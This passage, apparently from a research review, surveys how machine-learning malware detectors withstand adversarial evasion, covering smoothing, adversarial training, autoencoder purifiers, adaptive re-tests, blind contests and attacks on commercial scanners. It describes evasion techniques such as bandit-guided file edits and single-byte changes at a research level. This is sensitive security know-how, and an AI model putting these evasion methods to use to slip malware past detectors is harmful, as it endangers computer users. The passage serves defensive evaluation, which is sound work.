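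| Detector | F1, same period | F1, programs from 2019 to 2022 | Robustness | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| BBDnn, fixed-size chunks | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| BBDnn, random deletion | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 3.0 |
| BBDnn, random masking | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 2.4 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| MalConv, fixed-size chunks | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
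| MalConv, random deletion | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 1.7 |
| MalConv, random masking | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 2.4 |
| Decision trees on designed features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.14 |

The loss in ordinary performance ranged from none to severe. Random deletion slightly improved BBDnn, while masking bytes ruined it. Random smoothing was also slow because it needs 100 classifications per file. Classifying chunks was fast because each one is small.

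Smoothing made both networks easier to evade in these tests. Ponte and colleagues suggest that the attacks insert so much content from benign programs that many of the copies or chunks look benign, and so the vote comes out benign. The results don't contradict the proofs, because the attacks made changes far larger than the certified sizes. But a guarantee for a hundred bytes may be of little use against an attacker who can add megabytes.

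Ponte and colleagues didn't measure how many programs each method could certify, because random deletion would have needed about 4,000 copies of each program. They attacked the smoothed networks only with programs crafted against other detectors, so direct attacks could lower the scores further. They also set the unsmoothed detectors to a false positive rate of 1% but used majority vote for the smoothed ones, so the F1 scores reflect different false positive rates.

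Decision trees, which are not deep networks, performed best overall. They used features designed by experts. BBDnn's high robustness may be partly accidental, since much of the added content lies beyond the part of the file it reads.

### Detectors that adapt to changing malware

A defence also has to keep working after updates, because detectors need regular retraining as malware changes. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested this on AdvDA, a detector that represents Windows programs as images. Each month AdvDA trains on a fixed set of older programs, including malware from March to May 2024, and 500 labelled programs from the latest month. Part of its training makes the internal representations of old and new programs hard to tell apart, so that what it learned from the old programs still applies to the new ones.

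For each month from July to November 2024, Li, Akil and Bertino adapted the detector to that month's malware and tested it on the next month's. They compared nine configurations, one of them undefended, under two attacks. A white-box attack changes each pixel's brightness by up to 2 or 8 levels out of 255. MalGuise, a black-box attack, redirects some of a program's function calls through added instructions that have no effect, and uses the detector's score to choose the changes.

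Six configurations used pixel attacks in training, and two used MalGuise. Some used attacked versions of only the new programs, while others used attacked versions of both old and new programs. The pixel attacks on old programs either raised the classification loss or moved the prediction away from the original. The table gives averages over the five windows and over false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

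| Training | Evaded, 8-level pixel attack | Evaded, MalGuise | Malware detected without an attack | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| 2-level pixels, new programs | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 0.71 |
| 2-level pixels, both, loss | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| 2-level pixels, both, prediction | 86.7% | 11.6% | 69.0% | 1.08 |
| 8-level pixels, new programs | 79.5% | 14.1% | 58.8% | 0.71 |
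| 8-level pixels, both, loss | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| 8-level pixels, both, prediction | 15.6% | 14.8% | 60.1% | 1.08 |
| MalGuise, new programs | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, both | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Neither kind of training protected against the other attack. Networks trained on MalGuise missed all the malware after a pixel attack, just as the undefended detector did. Networks trained on pixel attacks did about as well against MalGuise as the undefended detector. The small differences between them mean little, because the results varied by 7 to 14 percentage points between windows.

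Even among pixel attacks, protection depended on the attack's strength. Training on both old and new programs with 2-level changes cut the success of the 2-level attack from 100% to under 4%, but most malware still evaded detection in an 8-level attack. For changes to real files, by contrast, Lucas and colleagues had found that training on weak attacks also protected against stronger ones.

Attacking the old programs as well was essential for defending against pixel attacks. Against MalGuise, it lowered the attack's success rate by only two points, while the detector lost more than half of its ability to catch unaltered malware. Li, Akil and Bertino explain that MalGuise's changes are specific to each program, so training on attacked old programs does little to help the detector with new ones.

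The pixel attack is a less realistic threat than MalGuise because an attacker couldn't shift every pixel of the image and still have a working program. For the same reason, the defence's failure to carry over from the pixel attack to MalGuise suggests that other defences trained on altered vectors, including DAEs, may also fail against attacks that produce working programs. Drebin features are closer than pixels to what an attacker can change, so defences trained on them may carry over better.

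MalGuise had little success against the undefended detector, although it evaded MalConv more than 90% of the time. Li, Akil and Bertino attribute this low success to the image network, which had learned from photographs to ignore small local changes. But an image detector built on the same type of network received a robustness score of 0.01 from Ponte and colleagues, because it failed under even their weakest attacks. Those attacks rewrote the file's header or inserted content near its start, so AdvDA might resist MalGuise and still be easy to evade in other ways.

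### Adversarial training against malicious Python packages

Most of these tests used collected datasets. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, also used an adversarially trained detector to look for malicious packages as they appeared on PyPI, the public repository from which Python programmers install code. Their detector is not a deep network, so the results are more relevant to adversarial training as a method than to deep classifiers.

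The training attack disguised the source code of malicious packages without changing what the code did, and it used only the detector's score to choose the edits. The disguised packages got past several existing detectors 87% of the time. Training on these packages made the new detector 2.5 times as robust to them.

The benefit was smaller on real packages. Among 122,398 packages collected over 80 days, the adversarially trained detector found six (10%) more obfuscated malicious packages than the ordinary version, but two fewer unobfuscated ones. These packages were not designed to evade this detector, so the test measures how well the training carries over to ordinary obfuscation, not how well the detector withstands an attacker who targets it.

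Montaruli and colleagues also chose the detection threshold to suit the user. They set it for a false positive rate of 0.1% for PyPI's maintainers. Over 37 days and 91,949 packages, the detector found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised 2.18 false alarms, so slightly more than half of its alarms were correct. PyPI had abandoned an earlier malware scanner because it raised too many false alarms. A software company that used only 1,596 packages could use a threshold set for a 10% false positive rate, which gave its security team 1.24 false alarms a day.

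## Re-tests by attackers who know the defence

In May 2025, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi used the same method to attack *PAD* twice. PAD pairs an adversarially trained classifier with an alarm. When the attack targeted only the classifier, 3.3% of the malware evaded detection, compared with 94.6% when it also took the alarm into account.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call tests with attacks that ignore the defence "of very limited utility". Researchers developed the standard attacks and their settings against earlier defences, so they may fail against a new one because of problems that an attacker could easily fix. Carlini and colleagues also apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows how it works. A defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can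 work it out from the system's outputs.

### What an adaptive test requires

An adaptive test has to attack the whole pipeline. If an autoencoder *r* cleans the input of a classifier *f*, the attack needs the slope of *f*(*r*(**x**)), but some cleaning stages have no usable slope. Athalye and colleagues get around this by running the real cleaning stage to compute the label, but treating it as if it returned its input unchanged when they compute the slope:

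∇*f*(*r*(**x**)) ≈ ∇*f* evaluated at *r*(**x**).

The approximation works because a cleaning stage changes most inputs very little. It can also help attack a smooth autoencoder whose gradients have become too small to follow.

The attack also has to be strong enough to defeat the undefended model. In Podschwadt and Takabi's comparison, BGA let no additional malware evade the undefended networks, so withstanding it there would not have shown that a defence works. The tester then has to keep raising the number of changes the attack may make. The toy denoiser fails only at the third addition, so a tester who stopped at two would conclude that the defence works.

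Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success rate against its budget, raising the budget until the rate reaches 100%. If the attacker can only add features, some malware may never evade the classifier, and the tester then has to show that the limited set of allowed changes is the reason. They also point out that a malware author needs to preserve the program's behaviour but doesn't need to keep the change small, so a low budget is harder to justify for malware than for images.

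If an attack barely lowers the detection rate, the tester should first suspect that the attack is faulty. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes an example from image recognition, a defence called Sabre. Sabre's original tests found higher accuracy after 100 steps of a gradient attack than after one, which should have been a warning. The tests included no adaptive attack, and correcting one line of Sabre's code was enough to break the defence. One simple check is to double the number of steps. If more malware then evades detection, the first attack stopped too early.

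If two attacks each leave 90% of the malware detected but succeed on different programs, an attacker who tries both evades detection with 20% of the malware. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise counting a defence as beaten on an input if any of the attacks succeeds. The published tables for malware defences mostly give one detection rate per attack, and even the lowest of these can overstate how much malware the defence would detect if an attacker tried every attack.

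Knowing about the defence doesn't guarantee a good attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. The teams behind almost all of these defences had already tried adaptive attacks, yet Tramèr and colleagues substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen using only known techniques. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones they replaced. Twelve of the thirteen teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

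In one of these techniques, which resembles mimicry, the attacker picks an ordinary input from another class and changes the attacked input until the network's inner layers respond to both in nearly the same way. Tramèr and colleagues found this effective against many defences that try to detect adversarial examples.

### Autoencoder defences for images

Researchers have known for over a decade that autoencoders are weak against adaptive attacks. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, trained an autoencoder to turn attacked images of handwritten digits back into the originals. Four networks that had misclassified nearly all the attacked images had error rates of only 2% to 9% once the autoencoder was added, even when it had learned from attacks on a different network. A DAE trained only on weak random noise did almost as well,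 with error rates of 5% to 12%.

Gu and Rigazio then attacked the autoencoder and the classifier as a single network. These attacks needed only 40% to 59% as much distortion as attacks on the classifier alone, so the defence helped this attacker. The plain DAE had the same problem. Gu and Rigazio suggest that an autoencoder trained without regard to the labels has blind spots of its own, and they recommend training the whole network together. Their version of this penalised each layer for responding strongly to small changes. It raised the distortion an attacker needed by 8% to 27%, but the attacks still always succeeded.

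*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) combined the two uses of autoencoders by rejecting images far from normal data and repairing the rest. Against attackers who didn't know about the defence, it kept accuracy on digits above 99% for nine of ten attacks. Meng and Chen acknowledged that white-box attacks defeated it completely. They argued for keeping the autoencoders' weights secret and picking one of several autoencoders at random for each input, which raised accuracy under a strong attack from 0% to 80%.

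Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, broke MagNet without learning the secret weights. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for an image **x′** that would get past all of them, by minimising

‖**x′** − **x**‖² + *w*<sub>1</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *ℓ*(*r<sub>j</sub>*(**x′**)) + *w*<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> max(*D<sub>j</sub>*(**x′**) − *τ<sub>j</sub>*, 0).

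The first term keeps the change small. In the second, *ℓ* is high until the classifier gives the attacker's target label to the image repaired by the *j*-th autoencoder. The third is positive if the alarm score *D<sub>j</sub>* exceeds its threshold *τ<sub>j</sub>*. The weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> set the relative importance of the three terms. Carlini and Wagner set stricter thresholds for their own alarms than MagNet used, to leave a margin.

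The resulting images fooled the real MagNet 99% of the time on digits and 100% on small colour photographs. They needed 37% and 50% more distortion, respectively, than attacks on an undefended network. Keeping an autoencoder's weights secret therefore gives little protection, because an attacker can train similar ones. Carlini and Wagner recommend testing any claim of grey-box security with attacks built on a copy of the defence. The grey-box tests of HashTran-DNN and MalPurifier didn't meet this standard, because they used surrogates or classifiers without the autoencoder.

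They also beat APE-GAN, a purifier built from a generative adversarial network, every time by computing gradients through the purifier. The purified images were further from the originals, at an average distance of 5.8, than the attacked images were, at 4.3. After the third addition, the toy denoiser's output is also further from the original than its input is.

Image purifiers have become much more sophisticated since then, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports a similar weakness in several that use diffusion models. These purifiers protected classifiers against ordinary gradient attacks. However, attacks computed using gradients through one stand-in purifier also fooled classifiers behind the others, more often than attacks designed specifically for diffusion purifiers did.

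Kim and colleagues report results more favourable to autoencoders, since their autoencoder gave some protection even when they attacked the whole pipeline. But under the Carlini–Wagner attack, it raised accuracy only from 8.5% to 9.4% on digits and from 9.7% to 10.8% on photographs. They also placed an autoencoder in front of an adversarially trained classifier. This improved accuracy under attack on digits but reduced it on photographs, so combining the two methods does not always help.

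### The 2025 re-test of malware defences

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi applied this kind of testing to Android malware. They used Malscan, a collection of 11,583 malicious and 11,613 benign apps from 2011 to 2018, with 10,000 Drebin features per app. They report attacking 3,104 malicious test apps, but the 20% test split they describe should contain only about 2,300. Each gradient attack ran for 10,000 steps, with settings tuned to each defence.

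Their main attack was σ-binary. If the defence has an alarm, the attack also penalises alarm scores above the threshold and searches for the best balance between fooling the classifier and avoiding the alarm.

They tested an undefended network and seven defences. Four of the defences add an alarm to an ordinary classifier:

- DNN<sup>+</sup> has a second detector with an extra class for adversarial examples.
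- KDE checks whether the outputs of the classifier's last inner layer look like those for normal programs.
- DLA trains a second network on the outputs of all the inner layers.
- ICNN is the convex alarm from *PAD* without the adversarial training.

Two others use adversarial training without an alarm. AT-rFGSM trains on a rounding attack like those of Al-Dujaili and colleagues, and AT-MaxMA trains on the most damaging of several gradient attacks. The seventh is *PAD* itself. In the table, every alarm counts as a "malicious" label.

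| Defence | Benign apps flagged | Evaded with up to 10 changes | Evaded with up to 50 changes | Evaded with no limit | Median changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| DNN<sup>+</sup> | 6.2% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| KDE | 5.5% | 93.1% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| DLA | 4.3% | 91.2% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| ICNN | 10.6% | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| AT-rFGSM | 6.5% | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% | 10 |
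| AT-MaxMA | 9.6% | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% | 30 |
| *PAD* | 10.4% | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% | 13 |

With 20 changes, an attacker who knew about the four alarms without adversarial training could get all the malware past them. These alarms also caused more false alarms than the undefended network. Even an attacker who didn't know about the alarms evaded three of them, KDE, DLA and ICNN, with 92% to 98% of the malware.

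AT-MaxMA was the hardest to evade. An attacker needed a median of 30 changes, compared with 13 for *PAD*, and AT-MaxMA still detected a third of the malware after up to 50. When the number of changes had no limit, *PAD* did better, but by only two percentage points. Both defences would give an app store many more false alarms. Out of 99,000 benign apps, AT-MaxMA would flag about 9,500 and *PAD* about 10,300, compared with 3,100 for the undefended network.

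The results for *PAD* are much worse than those its developers published. On the same collection of apps, *PAD* had reported detection rates of at least 83.45% under all but the strongest mimicry attacks. The new attack explains only part of the gap. Three standard versions of projected gradient descent, run for 10,000 steps, got 69% to 80% of the malware past *PAD*, and mimicry got 67% past it. Better rounding also raised the share of malware that evaded *PAD* under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 8% to 37%. Differences in how the two teams trained *PAD* might explain some of the rest.

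No single standard attack would have reliably tested all the defences. The version of projected gradient descent that changes one feature per step got 69% of the malware past PAD but only 33% past AT-MaxMA. A tester who used only this attack would have ranked AT-MaxMA far ahead of PAD and reported a 67% detection rate for it, but that rate falls to about 3% under the σ-binary attack.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi had an interest in making their attack look strong, just as developers want their defence to look robust. The attackers' interest distorts the evidence less, because an evasive vector proves that a weakness exists, whereas a failed attack may only mean that the search was poor. A more serious limitation is that they altered feature vectors and built no working apps. They limited which features could change, but an app that needs 30 changes may be much harder to produce than one that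 needs four.

### Indirect evidence about autoencoders for malware

The re-test included no autoencoder defence. The paper lists FD-VAE, MalPurifier and the DAE framework of Li and colleagues among the works whose tests used too few steps and the same attack settings for every defence. It also states, without reporting a supporting experiment, that FD-VAE and HashTran-DNN often perform poorly against adaptive attacks. No independent team appears to have published an adaptive test of a DAE for malware since then, so the evidence against these defences is indirect.

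The comparison that Zhou and colleagues ran for MalPurifier is the closest thing to an outside test of an autoencoder. When they kept the best result from three gradient attacks, FD-VAE detected 1.3% of the malware on Drebin and 7.1% on Androzoo. FD-VAE was a rival to their own method, but if they rebuilt it faithfully, the evasive vectors they found are evidence against it. Like the four alarms that failed in the 2025 re-test, FD-VAE has no adversarial training.

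The evidence on MalPurifier comes mainly from how *PAD* fared in the same set of tests. Zhou and colleagues measured a lowest white-box detection rate for *PAD* of 77% on Drebin and 40% on Androzoo, while σ-binary reduced *PAD*'s detection rate to about 5% on Malscan. The datasets differ, but the gap suggests that the attacks Zhou and colleagues used were too weak to find most of *PAD*'s weaknesses. *PAD*'s detection rate on Drebin was also exactly 94.25% under seven of their 17 attacks, but this constancy did not mean that *PAD* was robust. MalPurifier's results show the same pattern to a greater extent, with 11 of the 17 attacks leaving detection unchanged. MalPurifier might still hold up better than *PAD* because it repairs vectors instead of raising an alarm.

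The DAE framework of Li and colleagues has more in its favour, because Li and colleagues attacked the DAE networks with full access and trained them together with the classifier, as Gu and Rigazio had recommended. But their attacks mostly ran for about 100 steps, and adversarial training, which provides much of the framework's protection, failed in the re-test when the attacker could make enough changes. Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. Similarly, adding the DAE lowered detection under three of Li and colleagues' attacks.

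The developers of *PAD* don't appear to have published a reply to the re-test. Zhou and colleagues concede that an informed attacker could get around MalPurifier, but they didn't run σ-binary for their revised paper. They have released their code, as have Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, so another team could run the test. σ-binary handles a classifier paired with a detector for adversarial examples, so that team would first have to adapt it to follow gradients through a purifier.

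## Blind challenges, working programs and commercial scanners

In most of the tests so far, the defenders chose the attacks or knew which features an attacker could change. The maker of a real malware detector has neither advantage. Organisers of a blind challenge recreate this situation by altering programs with an undisclosed method and asking participants to classify them.

### The AICS'2019 challenge

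MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran such a contest for AICS'2019, a workshop on artificial intelligence for cyber security. The organisers reported that more than 300 participants tried to download and classify the data. Li and colleagues won with a framework they had developed for the contest, which trains a DAE as part of the classifier.

The data covered five types of Windows malware: viruses, worms, Trojans, adware and packed malware, whose code is compressed or encrypted. The organisers ran each program, recorded its API calls, and used single calls and sequences of two or three calls as the 106,428 features. They replaced the names of the calls and malware types with numbers, so participants couldn't tell what a feature meant or which changes would leave a program working. The training set had 12,536 unaltered samples, labelled by type. The test set had 3,133 samples, and participants knew only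 that some had been altered.

Some features in the first version of the test set had negative values, a sign of tampering, so the organisers replaced the set. In the new version, Li and colleagues could see only that some test samples had more non-zero features than the training samples did. They guessed that the attacks had changed few features on average.

The organisers calculated an F1 score for each of the five malware types and averaged them to get the Macro F1, so rare types counted as much as common ones. This matters because 69% of the training samples were of one type. On similar data, a detector that always predicted that type would be 69% accurate but have a Macro F1 of only 16%. The final score was the harmonic mean of the Macro F1 scores on unaltered and altered samples.

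The winning entry averaged the outputs of ten networks, each of which used a random half of the features. All ten reduced every feature to 0 or 1 (binarization) and used adversarial regularization, which trains a network on samples with small changes. Four of the ten also had a denoising autoencoder. The entry reached a Macro F1 of 88.30% on unaltered samples and 63.0% on altered ones, for a final score of 73.60%.

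After the contest, the organisers released the correct labels, and Li and colleagues trained more networks, none with a DAE, to find out what had helped.

| Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Macro F1, unaltered | Accuracy, altered | Macro F1, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.24% | 88.91% | 63.46% | 35.00% |
| Binarization | 95.80% | 87.99% | 63.79% | 35.47% |
| Adversarial regularization | 95.66% | 87.98% | 72.02% | 58.93% |
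| Both | 95.62% | 87.87% | 75.22% | 59.87% |
| Ensemble of five with both | 95.93% | 88.58% | 76.02% | 62.95% |

The 76.02% accuracy that the paper's abstract gives as the winning result belongs to the later five-network ensemble, which had no DAE and did as well as the winning entry. The contest doesn't show whether the DAE helped, because Li and colleagues didn't compare otherwise identical networks with and without one. They could also check the later networks against the correct labels, which they couldn't do during the contest.

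Most of the improvement came from adversarial regularization, which raised the Macro F1 on altered samples by 24 percentage points and lowered it on unaltered ones by about one. When random noise in this training could change up to 10% of the features, the Macro F1 on altered samples was 56%, compared with 50% without noise and 51% when the noise could change up to 20%.

Training for longer made the network worse at handling the organisers' attacks. After about ten passes through the data, its loss on altered test samples rose sharply, while its loss on unaltered ones barely moved. Li and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised the changes it saw in training. They suggest that methods that learn without labels may be important when the defender doesn't know which manipulations an attacker will use. This is an argument for autoencoders, but the contest didn't test it.

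### Comparison with the laboratory results

In their laboratory tests on Drebin, Li and colleagues measured much higher averages.

| | Drebin tests | AICS'2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Android apps | Windows malware |
| Features | 10,000, from examining the files | 106,428, from running the programs |
| Possible labels | Malicious or benign | Five types of malware |
| What the defender knew | The manipulation set | Nothing about the changes |
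| What the attacker knew | The data and features, or everything | Nothing about the defence |
| Ensemble of five | Adversarial training and DAE | Binarization and adversarial regularization |
| Accuracy on altered samples | 98.49% (grey-box), 89.14% (white-box) | 76.02% |

Li and colleagues conclude from the gap that a defender should learn as much as possible about the attacks. The results for the plain, undefended network give this some support. In the laboratory, four of the grey-box attacks cut its detection rate to 0.25%, while in the contest it still labelled 63% of the altered samples correctly. The defence, however, performed worse against the contest attacks than against the laboratory attacks.

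Still, the gap doesn't show how much knowing the attack helps, because the contest and Drebin tests differed in too many other ways. The contest data contained no benign programs, so an error meant mistaking one type of malware for another, such as a worm for a Trojan. That isn't evasion as defined here, since the program is still classified as malware. Sorting malware into five types was also harder than separating it from benign apps, and the rarest type had only 512 training samples. Even without an attack, the plain network was 96.2% accurate in the contest and 99.3% on Drebin.

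The contest was in one respect easier for the defender than white-box tests in the laboratory, because the organisers prepared their attacks without knowing the defences. An attacker who had studied the winning ensemble might have lowered its score further.

### Other contests

Later in 2019, the data-mining conference KDD hosted the *Robust Malware Detection Challenge*, in which participants worked with vectors recording which functions a program imports. Defenders had to build accurate deep networks that resist attacks, and attackers had to evade adversarially trained ones. A team of four from TU Delft won both tracks, according to the university's *Victory at the Robust Malware Detection Challenge*. *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search* (Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2020) reports that the team's search method won in both attack and defence,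 which fits the min-max view of adversarial training.

Endgame's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, also held in 2019, used actual programs. Contestants could inspect the code and weights of the three open-source detectors they attacked, so the competition wasn't blind. They had to alter fifty malicious Windows programs to evade the detectors while keeping the programs' original functions. Microsoft's *machine learning security evasion competition 2020 invites researchers to defend and attack* (2020) reports that several contestants found ways to get past all three detectors at once.

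The 2020 edition added a track for defenders and required winners to publish their methods. Quiring and colleagues won the defence track and credited "diversification" in the full title of their paper, *Against All Odds* (2020). A team from UFPR, a Brazilian university, entered both tracks. Its baseline defence was a random forest trained on Brazilian malware, using features such as the libraries and functions a program lists.

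An attack track also offsets developers' incentive to make their defences look robust, because contestants win by breaking those defences. Of these contests, only AICS'2019 had a winning entry that clearly included a DAE.

### Whether altered malware still works

Endgame's contestants had to keep their programs working. In 2020, Li and colleagues tested whether apps still ran after one of their attacks, the Adam version of projected gradient descent, had altered them to evade the plain network. They tried the original and altered versions of ten malicious Drebin apps in an Android emulator. All 20 files loaded, but two of the originals failed to run, as did five of the altered apps, including the altered versions of those two.

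The attack therefore broke three of the eight apps that had worked. With so few apps, the true share of working apps it breaks could be between about 9% and 76%. The test also checked only whether the apps ran, not whether they still did harm.

*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem much more thoroughly. It reviewed ten earlier attacks said to produce working Android apps and found that none had been tested well enough to show that the malicious behaviour survived. Some of the attacks' developers had checked only that the altered app could be repackaged. Others had installed or launched it, often by hand and for only a few apps.

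Scano and colleagues used three increasingly strict tests. They checked whether each altered app installed and whether it ran without a fatal error, then compared its API calls with the original's while a program operated both apps in the same way. They ran the apps on a phone because some malware hides its behaviour when it detects an emulator. The table gives the results for their own attack, also called DroidBreaker, and for three earlier ones.

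| Attack | Installed | Ran without fatal errors | Kept the original's API calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker, white-box | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
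| DroidBreaker, black-box | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

(For the version with two repairs, the text of the paper gives 38 instead of 32.)

Successful installation is weak evidence that an app works. The original code for the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues produced only four apps from 100 attempts against Drebin's classifier. After one repair, all 100 apps installed, but none of the 50 that Scano and colleagues tried would run. Pierazzi and colleagues had used this attack to illustrate their requirements for a realistic attack, which include preserving the program's behaviour.

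Scano and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, DroidBreaker, and had to repair the older code themselves. They also tested on a single phone with Android 11, so an older attack might have done better on the Android versions of its time. For ADE, however, they tested altered apps that ADE's developers had released, and only 8 of 50 kept their behaviour. They attribute DroidBreaker's four failures to the tools for unpacking and monitoring apps.

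Broken apps inflate attack success rates, because an app that no longer works is harmless but still counts as an evasion if the detector labels it benign. Scano and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each success rate by the share of apps that still worked. Against Drebin's classifier on apps from 2018, AdvDroidZero's success rate fell from 84% to 48% and DroidBreaker's from 94% to 86%, with up to 40 queries per app. On apps from 2020 to 2022, AdvDroidZero's rate fell from 31% to 18% and DroidBreaker's from 96% to 88%. The correction is approximate because it assumes that apps that evade detection break as often as apps that are detected.

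The same problem affects the evidence on purification. When Zhou and colleagues tested *MalPurifier* against AdvDroidZero, they excluded only apps that crashed or could not be packaged. In the phone tests, 14 of the 42 AdvDroidZero apps that ran without a fatal error no longer made the same API calls. Some of the apps that evaded MalPurifier may therefore have been broken. If so, its detection rate on working malware would be somewhat higher than the published figure.

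Producing working malware didn't require changing more features than editing feature vectors alone. With full knowledge of the detector, DroidBreaker changed an average of one feature to evade Drebin's classifier and 6.2 to evade a hardened version, the same as an attack that edited only vectors. The repaired version of the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues changed 20.7 and 26.6 features, respectively, mostly through unpredicted side effects.

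This weakens the objection that vector attacks describe programs nobody could build, at least where a few changes are enough. However, both detectors in this comparison add up weighted features, and neither is a deep network. It remains unclear whether an attacker could make 30 changes to an app and keep it working. That was the median number needed to evade the adversarially trained network that resisted evasion best in the 2025 re-test by Jafari and Shameli-Sendi.

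In *MAB-MALWARE*, Song, Li and colleagues (2020) compared their changes to Windows malware with those of an earlier attack tool, Gym-Malware. They applied one change at a time to samples and checked in a sandbox whether the programs still behaved as before. Behaviour was unchanged in 96.44% of the files altered by their tool, but in only 36.76% of those altered by Gym-Malware. Both tools used similar kinds of change, so the difference came mainly from how carefully each rewrote the file.

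### Attacks on commercial scanners

Outsiders can only infer how commercial products differ from research models. Song and colleagues attacked three unnamed leading antivirus products and two research models, MalConv and EMBER. MalConv is a neural network that reads raw bytes, and EMBER applies decision trees to 2,350 designed features. The attacker knew nothing about the detectors and saw only whether they flagged a file.

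The method treats each possible change, together with any content it adds, as a slot machine with an unknown chance of success. It tries many changes at first, then gradually favours those that have helped malware evade detection. Once a file evades the detector, the method removes every change that wasn't needed, so that it counts only the useful ones as successes. Usually only one or two changes remained.

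The attack evaded MalConv with 97.7% of the malware and EMBER with 74.4%. It evaded the static scanners of the three commercial products with 32% to 48%. Against one product, choosing changes at random eventually worked about as well, which means much of that product's weakness was unrelated to the learning method.

Altered files that evaded the research models rarely evaded the commercial products. More than 80% of the files that evaded one research model also evaded the other, although the two models use different features. Fewer than 7% transferred between the research models and the commercial products. An attacker who trains a surrogate on public data may therefore achieve little against a commercial product, even though direct attacks on it often succeed. Earlier surrogate attacks on networks trained on Drebin transferred far better, but in those tests the attacker usually had the defender's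 features and training data.

The leftover changes suggest why transfer was so low. Evading the research models usually required adding a lot of content, which changed the overall byte distribution. The commercial scanners often reacted to simpler properties, such as the number of sections in a file or a section's name. Against each of two products, Song and colleagues got more than 30 of 1,000 malicious programs past detection by changing a single byte in each program, which suggests that the products had recognised those programs by an exact fingerprint.

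Song and colleagues suggest that vendors accept such weaknesses because simple rules are fast and cause few false alarms, and because other parts of the product can catch malware once it runs. They tested this by running 30 altered ransomware samples that had passed the static scanners. Two of the three products blocked the samples. The third let all 30 encrypt files while it was offline, but detected all of them when it could contact the vendor's servers. Evading a static scanner is therefore often not enough to infect a computer.

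These products have changed since 2020, but *DroidBreaker* provides more recent evidence. Scano and colleagues submitted 100 malicious Android apps to VirusTotal and let their attack make up to ten queries for each. On average, 27% of about 70 engines flagged the originals and 13% flagged the altered apps. They also submitted copies with a new digital signature but the same code, and 22% of the engines flagged these. Re-signing alone therefore explains about a third of the drop. The VirusTotal test of the conditional VAE attack did not include this control.

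None of these tests shows how a DAE would perform in a commercial product. Neither the research models that Song and colleagues attacked nor the Android detectors in *DroidBreaker* contain a DAE, and vendors don't disclose enough to tell whether their products do.

### A ranking of Windows detectors

A vendor also needs a detector that stays accurate as software changes and runs quickly on an ordinary computer. In *EXE-Bench*, published in July 2026, Ponte and colleagues combined these requirements into one score for each of 30 static Windows detectors:

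overall score = (*P* + *T* + *R* + *I*) / 4.

*P* is the F1 score on programs from the training period, *T* is the average F1 score on programs from 2019 to 2022, and *R* is the robustness score. *I* measures speed and equals *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>, where *t* is the number of seconds the detector takes per file. A detector that takes three seconds gets 0.05.

Decision trees on designed features scored highest, at 0.86. The byte-reading network BBDnn scored 0.85, a version of it that classifies fixed-size chunks scored 0.80, and MalConv scored 0.67. BBDnn nearly matches the trees because it is faster. On the average of the other three measures, the trees score 0.86 and BBDnn scores 0.81.

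Speed influenced the ranking more than any other measure. Without speed, the version of BBDnn that deletes random bytes rises from 22nd place to fourth. A service that scans files on powerful servers might therefore choose a different detector than a service that runs on laptops. Ponte and colleagues provide an interactive version of the ranking that lets users set their own weights.

The ranking includes no DAE or other autoencoder. Adding one would be informative because existing tests of DAEs provide little evidence of how well they cope with newer software. A DAE might learn the patterns of old programs so closely that its reconstructions make new benign programs look unusual. It would probably lose little on speed, since it needs only one extra pass through a small network. *EXE-Bench* also covers only static analysis, so it can't show how a detector performs as one part of a larger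 product.

### Detectors with several stages

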